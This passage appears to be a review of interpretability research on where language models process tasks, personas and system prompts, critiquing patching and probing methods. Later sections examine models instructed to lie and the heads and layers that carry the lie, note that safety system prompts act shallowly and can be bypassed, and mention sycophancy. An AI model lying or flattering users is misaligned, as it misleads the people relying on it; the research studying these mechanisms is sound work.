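In Pythia-2.8B, a base model with 32 layers, the model still gave the equivalent of "Bob" when patched before layer 13, and gave the equivalent of "Valencia" when patched after layer 27. When Variengien and Winsor patched at layers 15 and 16, it answered "Paris" as reliably as it answers ordinary questions. They call this request patching. It gave the intended answer at least 70% of its normal probability in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task they tried, across 18 models from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. In Llama 2 70B, which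 has 80 layers, the best layers were between 39 and 43 for every task. The patch also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the patched state reflects the content of the question rather than the layout of the prompt.

In Pythia-2.8B, some of the heads that write the answer respond only to particular cities, such as Cusco. Patching single heads could therefore give different results from one story to the next, even though the layer-by-layer pattern stays the same.

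The request appears abruptly at the answer position. In Pythia-2.8B, the success rate rises from zero to the model's normal accuracy between layers 14 and 15. This jump probably shows where the request arrives, not where it is constructed. Variengien and Winsor suspect that much of the processing happens earlier, at the question's tokens, and that attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt. Accuracy, like flip rates, can also make a gradual arrival look sudden.

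Patching in a request state can override competing text in the prompt. Variengien and Winsor added distracting passages that led models to output a word unrelated to the question, then patched in the request state from a single trusted prompt. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12B and from zero to 70.5% in Pythia-410M. Any information the model uses has to reach the answer position, so a middle-layer patch there replaces what the model has gathered about the request from the whole prompt. Patching a single earlier token instead leaves information from the other tokens in place.

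### Function vectors from instructions and from examples

A prompt can also convey a task by demonstrations, for instance "Japan, Tokyo; Chile, Santiago; Egypt," followed by a blank. Many studies of task representations use only demonstrations, so it matters whether the model handles the two kinds of prompt alike. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared them by means of function vectors, a method that Todd and colleagues had introduced for demonstrations. The extraction goes as follows:

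1. Run many prompts that give the same task and average the output of each attention head at the last prompt token.
2. Take prompts that say nothing useful about the task, such as demonstrations with shuffled answers, insert one head's average output at a time, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Keep the 20 heads with the largest effects and add up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector.
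4. Add this vector to the residual stream of a prompt that has no instruction, about a third of the way through the network, and see whether the model performs the task.

The uninformative prompts for instructions were random text of similar probability, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. Across about 50 simple tasks, adding the instruction's function vector raised the best models' accuracy on queries given alone from below 20% to above 50%.

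The top 20 attention heads for instructions were mostly different from the top 20 for demonstrations. The two sets shared 7 heads in the 3B Llama 3.2 models and 4 in the 8B Llama 3.1 models. The top heads for demonstrations also had larger individual effects than those for instructions, which suggests that the models spread an instruction over more components.

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, taking the heads from one kind of prompt and the average outputs from the other. In most settings, combining instruction heads with demonstration outputs worked better than combining demonstration heads with instruction outputs. So the heads that matter for instructions also play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. Adding both function vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. The two vectors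 may carry complementary information, but part of the benefit may come from a stronger intervention, since adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models.

A function vector does little to locate where the model gathers an instruction. It sums the outputs of attention heads at various depths, all taken at the end of the prompt, and the experimenter chooses the layer at which to add it. If adding it a third of the way through the network works, the later layers can act on the vector, but the model may not normally have it by that depth.

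### Tasks that a probe can read but a patch cannot move

When demonstrations convey the task, patching a single token can fail completely. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B Instruct five demonstrations of one of eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals or repeating it. From layer 4 on, probes at the last demonstration token identified the task every time. Cheng and Zhang then replaced the state at that token with the average state from prompts for a different task, but the model did not switch tasks, whichever layer they patched. Replacing the state at the first token of the query did not make it switch either.

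Replacing all the demonstration tokens at once at layer 8 made the model capitalise words instead of repeating them in 96% of cases. Replacing only the answers in the demonstrations worked in 94% of cases, and replacing only the inputs did not work. Across three task pairs that transferred well, replacing all of the roughly 19 answer tokens succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 10% for replacing 10 tokens and at most 1% for replacing 7 or fewer.

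Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model distributes the task across the demonstrations as an output template. But the 96% result comes from one favourable pair of tasks. The average over all 56 ordered pairs was 16.7%, and only 7 pairs reached 50%.

The failure at single positions is also less surprising given that the receiving prompt still contained nearly all of its own demonstrations. If one demonstration token's state is replaced, the rest still show the old task, which the model can still follow. This is OR redundancy, where any one of several sources is enough. Zeroing the last demonstration token at layer 14 left accuracy at 100%, as we would expect if other tokens carry the same information. Cheng and Zhang also did not patch the answer position, the one place where earlier work on demonstrations had found task states that transfer.

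The peak at layer 8 may show where averaged states become usable rather than where the model determines the task. Cheng and Zhang replaced the states of the demonstration tokens with averages over ten prompts with different words. After the very first layer, replacing all of them changed the task in only 5% of cases. Copying the states of a single source run at that depth should have worked nearly every time, because it would be almost the same as typing in the source demonstrations. But the model can probably make little use of an average of early, word-level states.

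### The case for just-in-time task states

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives the main opposing account of when task states form. Its experiments did patch the answer position, in base Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each prompt gave examples as "Q:" and "A:" lines and ended with an "A:" for the model to complete. The colon in that final "A:" is the answer position. Copying its state from a middle layer to the last colon of a prompt without examples restored much of the accuracy on 12 of 14 simple tasks, and restored more when the source prompt had more examples.

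They repeated this with the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q", the colon after it and the line break before "A", copying each to the same token in the bare prompt. Accuracy stayed near zero for most tasks, but a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly at all of these tokens after one full example in the prompt. Li and colleagues distinguish this persistent trace of the task from the active state that can produce an answer, and argue that the model builds the active state only just before it responds.

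They also moved the state at the colon after "Q", which precedes the query, to the last colon, and this partly restored the task. So that token holds task information the model can use, even though patching it at its own position does almost nothing. The near-zero scores therefore depend on where the patch is applied as well as what it contains.

Patching the state at the last colon also works less well for some tasks. When a task called for a different operation on each of several words, the patch typically transferred only the first. States at the commas between the answers helped with the later operations. On two tasks that involve counting items in a list, the patch recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks rely on several tokens or layers together, and name single-token, single-layer patching as the main limitation of their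 study.

### How design could explain the disagreement

| Study | Task given by | Patched position | Task information left in the receiving prompt | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Instruction | Filler before the query | None | Reciprocal rank rises by up to 0.17 on the contrastive tasks (1B) |
| Variengien and Winsor | Question about a context | Answer position | A different question | New request followed in most models and tasks |
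| Cheng and Zhang | Demonstrations | One demonstration or query token | Demonstrations of another task | No transfer |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations | Answer position | None | Accuracy largely restored on most simple tasks |
| Li and colleagues | Demonstrations | Earlier formatting tokens | None | Accuracy near zero on most tasks |

Much of the apparent conflict may come from how the two studies measure success. If a patch lifts the right answer from thousandth to tenth place in every prompt, reciprocal rank rises by about 0.1 but accuracy stays at zero. The gains that Bigoulaeva and colleagues treat as evidence of an eager summary could therefore look like failures in the experiments of Li and colleagues, who count only exact answers.

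Where the model gathers the task probably also depends on the kind of prompt. A one-sentence instruction is complete at its full stop, so that is a natural place for the model to summarise it. Demonstrations have no such point, because each new pair adds evidence about a task the model still has to infer. Davidson and colleagues found little overlap between the heads used for demonstrations and those used for instructions, so it is risky to apply conclusions about demonstrations to instructions. A role or system prompt is more like an instruction than a list of examples.

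## Where personas, system prompts and orders to lie take effect

A role such as "You are a good student." is complete before the question begins, so the model could process it in advance, as it seems to do with short instructions. Poonia and Jain propose an account of this kind, in which attention in the middle layers carries the information built up at the role word towards the answer. Their evidence is that patching whole attention blocks had the largest effects in layers 9 to 11 of the 16 in Llama 3.2 1B.

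### How much a one-word persona changes

Poonia and Jain tried 16 personas on MMLU, the collection of exam questions behind the student prompts. Four were racial or national ("Asian"), four colours ("White"), four strengths ("bright") and four weaknesses ("dull"). The negative words lowered the probability of the correct letter by an average of 0.0027 compared with the positive ones, or about a quarter of a percentage point. The difference is statistically significant only because the average covers so many questions.

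The difference in accuracy between the good and bad students is hard to distinguish from chance. Exactly one of them was right on 517 questions, split 272 to 245, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Patching can therefore help explain why a particular letter changed, but the bad student shows hardly any general decline in performance to explain.

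Many of the 272 patched questions are probably near-ties, so several of the other personas may well answer them correctly. Patching in an activation from the "British" run could then restore a large share of the correct answers, even though that activation contains nothing about being a good student. Without the "British" patch as a control, a successful patch from the "good" run shows that the early blocks affect the answer, but not that they supply the quality of being good.

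### Direct and indirect effects

A block's indirect effect is the part of its influence that passes through later blocks, and its direct effect is the rest. Poonia and Jain measure the direct effect by leaving the corrupted run as it is until just before the final normalisation, then exchanging the block's contribution to the residual stream:

x_new = x_corrupted − m_corrupted + m_clean

Here m is the block's output in each run. The later blocks have already run on corrupted input, so the exchange doesn't change their outputs. An ordinary patch gives the total effect, and subtracting the direct effect gives the indirect effect. If the patch raises the score by 1.0 and the exchange raises it by 0.1, the indirect effect is 0.9.

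Poonia and Jain found direct effects only in late MLP blocks and infer that the early ones prepare information for later layers. That is surely true, but the architecture nearly guarantees it, and a block that only copied its input would show the same pattern. The logits come from the answer position alone, so an MLP output at the role word has a direct effect of exactly zero in every layer. When the patch covers all positions, the direct effect comes only from the block's output at the answer position, which the role has barely influenced in the first few layers.

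### Do the early MLP blocks process meaning?

Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLP blocks process the meaning of the role word. They reason that the two prompts have the same syntax, so a block whose output affects the result must be responding to semantics. They say this challenges older studies that found mainly syntactic or local features in early layers.

But replacing the first MLP block's output is close to replacing the word itself. Even if the block only gave each word its own fixed vector, as an embedding does, its outputs for "good" and "bad" would differ. Swapping them would change the answer as long as some later layer responded differently to the two vectors. The first MLP block, which matters for almost any prompt, is a likely place for such re-encoding.

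Word order is a further difficulty. "Good" comes before "student", so the causal mask keeps information about "student" out of the state at "good". In "You are a sharp student.", the state at "sharp" would be identical if the next word were "knife", so it can't indicate that "sharp" means clever here. The same is true of "bright" and "dull". Any similarity between the model's representations of a sharp student and a good one has to form at "student" or later.

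Poonia and Jain's results provide some evidence that this happens, because the MLP blocks just after the first had large effects when patched at every position but much smaller effects when patched only at the role word. Much of their effect must therefore come from other tokens, most likely "student" and the full stop. Patching each of these tokens separately would be an easy extension.

Poonia and Jain also examined which attention heads pick up the role. Of the twelve heads they studied, eight raised the correct answer's score when patched and four lowered it. Five consistently gave more attention to racial role words than to other role words. When Poonia and Jain replaced the first MLP output at "Asian" with the one from a "good" run, the heads that had favoured racial words attended to that position much less. This is evidence of a link between the first MLP block and the middle attention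 layers. It does not establish whether the heads respond to the role's meaning or to the token itself, because they would react in the same way if the patch had simply changed the word.

Two tests could separate them. In the first, which uses synonyms, the experimenter takes the first MLP block's average output over "intelligent", "bright" and "sharp", subtracts its average over "dull", "stupid" and "dumb", and adds the difference to the output at "bad". Since "good" and "bad" played no part in the averages, a shift towards the good student's answers would suggest that the block's output has a component for ability in general. Patching from "intelligent" instead of "good" is not enough, because at such an early layer this is close to typing "intelligent" into the prompt. The experimenter should repeat the test with the embeddings, because if the averaged embeddings work equally well, the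 MLP block has added nothing.

The second test spreads the role over several tokens. It uses the prompts "You are a student who never fails." and "You are a student who always fails.", and patches the state at "fails". The patched token is the same in both prompts, so the score at layer 0 is zero, and any later rise shows that the state contains information from the adverb. Replacing "fails" with "passes" reverses the role of the adverbs. If the state represents ability, "never fails" should have an effect similar to "always passes", but if it only records the adverb, the effect should be similar to that of "never passes".

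Both tests need a behaviour that depends on the persona more than exam accuracy does, such as the difficulty of an explanation written in the student's voice. They would also be worth running on more than one model family. Llama 3.2 3B gave results much like those of the 1B model, but in Qwen 2.5 1.5B the first attention layer and the 18th MLP layer also had large effects. Poonia and Jain don't explain this difference. Choe and colleagues traced factual recall in the same Qwen model, and early attention stood out there too.

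### Adding a persona to a task

Most role prompts ask for more than a letter. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts that combine a persona X with a task Y, such as asking for a haiku about Monday mornings in the role of Karl Marx. The question is whether the two contributions simply add up in the residual stream. To separate them, Xu compares four prompts:

| | Baseline task | Task Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
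| Baseline persona ("a thoughtful person") | BB | BY |
| Persona X | XB | XY |

With h for the state at one layer and position, the effects relative to the baseline are

Δ_X = h_XB − h_BB

Δ_Y = h_BY − h_BB

Δ_XY = h_XY − h_BB

and whatever fails to add up is the interaction:

I = Δ_XY − Δ_X − Δ_Y

Xu then took the full prompt XY, replaced the state at the answer position with the additive prediction h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y, and let the model continue. The measure was the KL divergence from the clean run over the next ten tokens, with the clean reply fed in token by token. In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B-IT, with four personas and three tasks, the median results were:

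| After layer | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 | 1.371 |

The pattern was similar in two small Qwen models, and in Gemma with eight longer personas and six tasks. Xu concludes that persona and task combine additively near the answer, in a band of early and middle layers.

For the early part of that band, there is a duller explanation. All four prompts end in the same token, so at the embeddings the four states at the answer position are identical. Both effects are zero there, the prediction equals the clean state, and the KL divergence must be 0. By layer 6, the persona may still have hardly reached the answer position. Then h_XB is close to h_BB and h_XY is close to h_BY, so

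h_BB + Δ_X + Δ_Y = h_XB + h_BY − h_BB ≈ h_BY ≈ h_XY

The prediction succeeds because the state contains almost no persona information to combine with the task. Even a poor prediction would do little harm at this depth, because Xu replaced only one state and the persona text is still in the prompt, where the remaining 20 layers can use it to correct the error.

Xu's KL results lack a simple comparison that would show whether this explanation is right. The comparison would replace the state at the answer position with h_BY, which comes from a prompt without the persona, and measure the same KL divergence. If the result is as low as with the additive prediction, the low value is not evidence for addition.

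The later layers are more informative because by then the state has more to combine. At layer 14, the cosine similarity between Δ_XY and the sum Δ_X + Δ_Y was 0.874, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But the task alone can produce a high value. If Δ_Y is four times as long as Δ_X and at right angles to it, the similarity would be 4/√17, or about 0.97, even if the persona had no effect in the combined prompt. The lengths of the two effects would show how much of the agreement is due to the persona.

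### What the marker test shows

Xu also checked whether the replies still sounded like the persona. For each of the eight longer personas, Xu chose marker words in advance, such as "reliability" for a software engineer and "symptoms" for a doctor. The model then wrote 80 tokens on each of three review tasks, which gives 24 combinations. The interventions were at the answer position at layer 14:

| Condition | Replies with at least one marker | Average number of different markers |
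| --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompt, no intervention | 16 of 24 | 1.21 |
| Additive prediction | 14 of 24 | 0.92 |
| Persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 | 0.96 |
| Task only, no persona text | 1 of 24 | 0.08 |

The marker test doesn't distinguish a state with the persona from one without it. Subtracting the persona effect from the same state (third row) left as many markers as putting in the additive prediction (second row). This undermines the second row as evidence that the prediction preserves the persona. The paper's abstract nonetheless presents the marker test as confirmation that the additive state carries persona-specific content.

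The scoring is also rough. The teacher's markers include "for example" and "understand", and the chef's include "balance" and "fresh", which many replies could contain by chance. The low score without persona text suggests that this happens rarely, but the 24 scores in that last row come from only three different replies. Without persona text, the prompt for a given task is the same for all eight personas, and the model always chose the most probable token, so it gave the same reply each time.

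The table shows that the persona text strongly affects the reply, but its contribution to one state at layer 14 has very little effect. Xu draws the same conclusion.

### The persona text stays in use while the model writes

When a model writes a reply, each new token can attend to every token before it, including the persona in the prompt. The KV cache stores the keys and values that attention needs for those earlier tokens. The persona can therefore influence every token of the reply directly through attention, rather than only through the last prompt token.

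Xu tested how much of a persona prompt's effect a single state can reproduce by inserting that state into a prompt without the persona. The receiving prompt contained the phrase "As a thoughtful person" and the same task. Before any intervention, its median KL divergence from the persona's reply was 3.05. Inserting the additive prediction at layer 14 reduced the divergence to 2.84, and inserting the actual state from the persona prompt reduced it to 2.64, closing only about 13% of the gap. Inserting the additive prediction at several layers reduced it to 2.81 at best, and the widest sets of layers brought almost no improvement.

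This failure contrasts with the request patches of Variengien and Winsor, in which one middle-layer state at the answer position was enough to make a model answer a different question. The models there only had to give short answers, such as the name of a city, whereas a persona has to influence word after word. Xu's measure averages over ten tokens, which may hide a transplant that works well for the first token and fails for the rest. Reporting the KL divergence for each token would show whether this happens.

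Xu attributes the persona's lasting influence to the model attending back to the persona text, but the experiments support this only by elimination. The task follows the persona in these prompts, so the task tokens can also hold copies of the persona, and the model could be attending to those instead. Attention knockout would distinguish the two routes by letting the model process the prompt normally, then blocking the reply tokens from attending to the persona words. If the markers disappear, the reply depended on the persona text itself. If they remain, the next step would be to block attention to the task tokens too.

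Patching one prompt position will tend to understate a persona's role in free text. To replace the persona throughout a reply, an experimenter has to change the stored states of all the tokens that carry it.

### System prompts in 17 models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, cover far more models than the persona studies, with 17 instruction-tuned models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 general questions under 20 system prompts and compared each layer's states with those from a run without a system prompt. Their measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be the matrix of states at one layer in the first run, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, and let Y be the same for the second run. After subtracting each column's average,

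CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both runs, even if one set of states is rotated or uniformly rescaled. Usama and Chang count a layer as affected if its average CKA falls below 0.95.

By this count, persona prompts affected an average of 50% of the layers in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Format instructions affected 45%, restrictions to a subject area 26%, and safety instructions only 7%, about the same as minimal prompts such as "You are an AI." A probe could still identify the prompt's category at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode safety instructions but that these have only a shallow effect, which explains why users can bypass them so easily.

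One weakness of this argument is that CKA doesn't change when the same vector is added to every token's state. If a system prompt adds a vector v to every state, each column's average rises by the corresponding entry of v, and the centring step subtracts it again, so CKA remains exactly 1. Adding one fixed vector is a standard way of steering a model, so a prompt could have a large effect on behaviour without changing CKA. Usama and Chang cite work in which a single direction controls refusal. A shift along such a direction would be easy to detect with a probe but would leave CKA unchanged, which is the combination they report for safety prompts.

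The questions are also a problem because they cover general facts, reasoning and writing, so an instruction to refuse violent or illegal requests never applies. Measuring how deeply a safety instruction acts would require comparing the runs on requests that it forbids.

### What the causal test of the system prompts can show

CKA describes a difference between two runs without showing that the difference matters, so Usama and Chang added a patching test:

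1. For each model, they selected the five layers with the lowest CKA and the five with the highest.
2. They ran ten requests for Python code under the system prompts.
3. They replaced the activations in one set of layers with those from the run without a system prompt, and then did the same for the other set.
4. They measured the change δ in the share of output lines that look like code.
5. A model passed if |δ| was more than 0.01 larger for the affected layers than for the unaffected ones.

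Sixteen of the 17 models passed, but the margin required to pass was only 0.01, or two lines out of the 200 in ten 20-line replies. The three largest models cleared it easily. Patching the affected layers changed the share by more than 0.42, and patching the other layers changed it by less than 0.03.

Even so, several features of the design could produce this result. The run without a system prompt is shorter, and the paper does not explain how positions are matched between the two runs. Because step 5 takes an absolute value, a patch that wrecks the reply counts as much as one that removes the system prompt's effect. The comparison between the two sets of layers is partly circular, because layers with a CKA near 1 will often have similar activations in both runs, and replacing activations with similar ones should change little. A fairer control would disturb the unaffected layers as much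 as patching disturbs the affected ones.

Depth is probably the most serious confound. If the patches cover only the tokens that both prompts share, later layers can attend to the system prompt again after an early patch, but few layers remain to do so after a late one. Late patches would then have larger effects regardless of where the system prompt takes effect. In Phi-3.5, Gemma-2, OLMo-2 and most of the Qwen models, CKA falls most steeply in the last 6% of the network, so the most affected layers may be mainly late ones. Comparing affected and unaffected layers at similar depths would remove this problem.

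The share of code lines can show the effect of an instruction to write only code, but it doesn't measure refusals, so passing this test is not evidence that CKA identifies the layers through which a safety prompt acts.

### Finding the order to lie in Llama 2

An order to lie has a much larger effect than a persona. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers, whether simple statements were true or false. On statements about science, the model was right 96% of the time under an honest system prompt and 4% of the time under one that told it to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must be using the truth of each statement and reversing it.

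The two system prompts have different lengths, so Campbell and colleagues patched only the last 25 positions, where the tokens match. They copied the outputs of the attention heads from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 had by far the largest effect, raising accuracy from 2% to 63%. These layers are 24% to 29% of the way through the network, so this is an early-layer intervention by the usual definition, although on a much larger model than most.

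The later layers could still attend to the order to lie in the system prompt, but in most cases the lie did not return. This suggests that layers 19 to 23 carry much of the order's influence to the tokens that follow it. The patch did not cover the order's own tokens, so the experiment does not show how the model processes them in earlier layers.

To find the heads responsible, Campbell and colleagues patched all the heads in the five layers except one, leaving out each head in turn. On a sample of 50 statements, only 46 heads, 0.9% of those in the model, lowered accuracy when left out. Patching just these 46 raised accuracy on all the science statements to 83%, more than patching the five layers completely did. Perhaps some of the other heads work against the honest answer.

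Patching the heads also had an effect on other topics, with a recovery score (the share of the gap restored) of 0.86 for science statements, 0.72 for companies and only 0.33 for inventions. The effect of the reverse patch, from the lying run into the honest one, depended on how the order to lie was worded. With the original lying prompt, it lowered accuracy on science statements from 96% to 20%. With a prompt that asked for answers "in a deceptive manner", it lowered accuracy only to 71%, even though patching in the honest heads' outputs had raised accuracy under that prompt from 8% to 89%. Under this prompt, the 46 heads were mostly necessary for lying but usually not sufficient.

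The number of patched positions turned out to matter a great deal. For the 46 heads and the science statements, the results were:

| Last positions patched | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 8.8% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 70.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% |

Patching the answer position alone did very little, so a study of only that position would have missed these layers almost entirely. The effect grew most when the patch also covered the 11th to 15th positions from the end. The reply in these prompts began with a fixed phrase of about a dozen tokens, so those positions are probably around the boundary between the user's turn and the reply.

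### Later evidence on lying

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found that the template tokens between the user's question and the reply matter for lying in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The order to lie came in the user's turn, just before a factual question. Huan and colleagues set MLP outputs to zero at these tokens, five layers at a time. Doing this in windows from layer 1 to about layer 15 made the model much worse at lying, and it often told the truth instead. The same intervention did much less harm when the model was already answering honestly.

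Huan and colleagues then blocked attention between particular tokens. The template tokens seem to receive information about the subject of the question around layer 10 and about the order to lie around layers 11 and 12. The last token receives the result around layer 13. Huan and colleagues describe the template tokens as a scratchpad for the lie. These are the first tokens that follow both the order and the question, so they are a convenient place to combine the two. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying to the rate of ordinary mistakes. As in Llama 2, a few heads had most of the effect, though Huan and colleagues chose these heads one at a time specifically to reduce lying.

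A second finding about Llama 2 has also held up. Campbell and colleagues trained probes at the answer position to separate true statements from false ones, once under the honest prompt and once under the lying prompt. Many of the probes from the two prompts agreed in the earlier layers, but from around layer 23 on they pointed in nearly opposite directions. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 156 lying prompts. The directions for the honest and lying prompts start out nearly parallel, begin to separate at about layer 9 and end up almost opposite.

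| Study | Model | What the researchers observed | Layers | Depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Campbell and colleagues | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | Honest attention outputs restore the truth | 19–23 of 80 | 24–29% |
| Huan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Template tokens read the subject and the order, then the last token reads them | 10–13 of 32 | 31–41% |
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The same kinds of intervention disrupt lying | 13–23 of 28 | 46–82% |
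| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The directions for truth begin to separate | From about 9 of 32 | From 28% |

The Llama models agree fairly well, but Qwen is clearly later, so the depth found in one family is a poor guide to another.

The reversal may reflect a gradual change in the state at the answer position, from representing the statement to representing the reply. This is a simpler explanation than a moment when the model turns a truth into a lie. A lying model replies "False" to a true statement where an honest model replies "True", so any direction that tracks the reply must reverse between the two conditions. Campbell and colleagues mention answer tokens as a possible explanation. In their model, attention layers before layer 40 added almost nothing directly to the logits for "True" and "False", so if the state represents the reply at layer 23, later layers still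 have to convert that representation into those logits.

Yang and colleagues also patched average outputs from lying runs into honest runs. Patching a few middle-layer heads changed both the answer and the direction, while patching the same number of random heads changed neither. Yang and colleagues say this points to a common cause but does not establish that the reversal produces the lie. When the model was told to lie but answered truthfully, its states still resembled those of successful lies along the direction that separates the two instructions, so the instruction to lie had reached the answer position.

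None of these experiments repeats the original patch on Llama 2, and the most extensive later comparison of heads can't settle the matter either. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared the heads involved in instructed lying with those involved in sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In seven models from five families, between 25% and 74% of the top heads were the same for both. But the paper ranked heads by how much their output changed at the last prompt token, where patching the 46 heads in Llama 2 had almost no effect. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the causal test also covered only the heads' direct effects on the logits. It would therefore miss heads like those in layers 19 to 23 of Llama 2, which affect the output almost entirely through later layers.

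## What instruction tuning changes about where a frame is used

The persona and lying experiments used chat models, so they don't show how much of a model's ability to handle a frame comes from instruction tuning and how much the base model already had. Researchers study this with two easily confused kinds of patching. They patch between two prompts in one model to locate the frame, as Pola and Balasubramanian did with their keywords, and between a base model and its tuned version on the same prompt to locate what training changed.

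The fixed scores at the ends of the curve show the difference. For the second kind, take the tuned model as the clean run and the base model as the corrupted one, and patch every position:

| Every position patched | After the embeddings | After the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between two prompts in one model | R = 1 | R = 1 |
| Between two models on one prompt | R ≈ 0 | R ≈ 1 |

The two models read the same tokens, and fine-tuning usually changes the embeddings very little, so swapping states there has almost no effect. After the last layer, the tuned model's states determine the logits, apart from small differences in the final normalisation and output weights. A curve from patching between models therefore starts near zero regardless of where the model sets the frame. Both runs also contain the same frame, so patching between them can't trace it.

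### Moral framing before and after tuning

*Decoded but Unused*, the study of moral framing by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, compares a base model with its tuned version, but all its patches are between prompts in the tuned model. Its 100 dilemmas are split equally between the series *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each dilemma has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of 400 to 900 characters. In one, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic version describes loyal self-sacrifice, and the condemning version describes a man his masters used as a tool. The measure is the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit at the answer position. The shift is this difference under the sympathetic version minus the same difference under the condemning version.

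| | Gemma-3-4B base | Gemma-3-4B tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean shift in logits | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% interval | −0.09 to +0.16 | +9.48 to +14.82 |
| Dilemmas with a positive shift | 51% | 83% |
| Probe accuracy at every layer | at least 0.85 | at least 0.85 |
| Best probe accuracy | 0.92 (layer 25) | 0.97 (layer 14) |
| Peak alignment with the judgment | 0.05 (layer 14) | 0.31 (layer 25) |

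Of the 17 dilemmas without a positive shift in the tuned model, 15 had a sympathetic version in which the wrongdoer tells the story. Nine other tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families also gave positive average shifts, from 3.60 to 17.75 logits. The comparison with a base model covers only Gemma-3-4B.

Alignment is the cosine between two directions:

ρ(ℓ) = cos(s_ℓ − c_ℓ, w_Yes − w_No)

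Here s_ℓ and c_ℓ are the average states at the answer position under the sympathetic and condemning versions, and w_Yes and w_No are the output vectors that turn the final state into the Yes and No logits. In the tuned model, ρ stays below 0.05 up to layer 22, peaks at layer 25 of 34 and then falls.

Konrad and colleagues ran the layer-20 patches at the answer position, described earlier, on the 83 dilemmas with a gap of at least 2 logits. Copying the condemning state into the sympathetic run recovered 0.885 of the gap, while the reverse recovered 0.521. They attribute the asymmetry to the model's tendency to condemn by default, since even the abstract versions scored −8 on average. Patching only the attention or MLP output of layer 20 recovered at most 0.22 of the gap, so most of the information had reached the answer position before that layer.

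The size of the recovery is less certain. With a stricter minimum gap of 4 logits, 65 dilemmas remain and the two scores fall to 0.787 and 0.234. If these are plain averages, the 18 excluded dilemmas averaged about 1.24 and 1.56. Both exceed full recovery, which suggests that small denominators inflated the original averages. For the sympathetic state, the true recovery may be closer to a quarter than a half.

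To find the attention heads involved, the study ranked heads in layers 10 to 25 by how far the framing changes their output along the "Yes" minus "No" direction. It then replaced the selected heads' outputs at the answer position with their averages over the dataset:

| Heads ablated in the tuned model | Remaining shift |
| --- | --- |
| None | +12.18 |
| Ten that push most towards the framing's verdict | +5.04 |
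| Ten that push most against it | +14.65 |
| Both sets | +7.51 |
| Ten random heads, average of ten draws | +12.41 |

The first ten heads account for 59% of the shift. They lie in layers 23 to 25, but the ranking makes this result more likely because it selects heads that write directly in the direction of the answer. A head that passes the frame on in some other form would score low, and the ranking excludes the first ten layers.

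### How far "decoded but unused" holds

Konrad and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents moral framing and that tuning changes whether the model uses it. The evidence that the base model doesn't use the framing comes from its behaviour, because the average gap of 0.04 leaves nothing for a patch to recover. Hardly any individual dilemmas would pass the 2-logit minimum either, since the confidence interval implies that the base model's shifts typically vary by only about 0.6 logits between dilemmas.

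A null result for "Yes" and "No" also doesn't show that the base model leaves the frame unused. A base model has learned to continue text, and may not treat the end of the prompt as a place to give a verdict. The frame could still affect how it continues the story or describes the servant. Konrad and colleagues found little alignment in the base model with other evaluative word pairs, such as "good" and "bad", but they tested these only at the same position and after the same question. Putting a few answered yes-or-no questions before the dilemma would help. If the base model answered plain factual questions correctly in this format and still showed no framing effect, there would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't use the frame.

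Such a control would also rule out a technical fault. According to the study's appendix, the standard loading code for Gemma-3 can give the model a random output matrix without any warning, which makes the alignment look like noise at every layer. Konrad and colleagues used a loader designed to avoid this, but the fault would also produce the flat alignment seen in the base model, so evidence that the same copy answers ordinary questions would be reassuring.

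The flat alignment adds less to the behavioural result than it seems to, because the logit gap is the dot product of the normalised final state and w_Yes − w_No. A model whose average gap doesn't change with the framing must therefore have almost no framing difference in that direction by the last layer, while a model whose gap shifts by 12 logits must have one.

A model can also use the frame at a middle layer where alignment is low. At layer 20 of the tuned model, ρ is still below 0.05, yet patching there recovers much of the gap. Konrad and colleagues also took four directions that capture much of the framing difference at that layer, made them perpendicular to the judgment direction, and removed them. This reduced the shift by 82%, compared with at most 23% for random directions. So the tuned model depends on framing information that is perpendicular to the judgment direction, and the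 base model might do the same for some other output.

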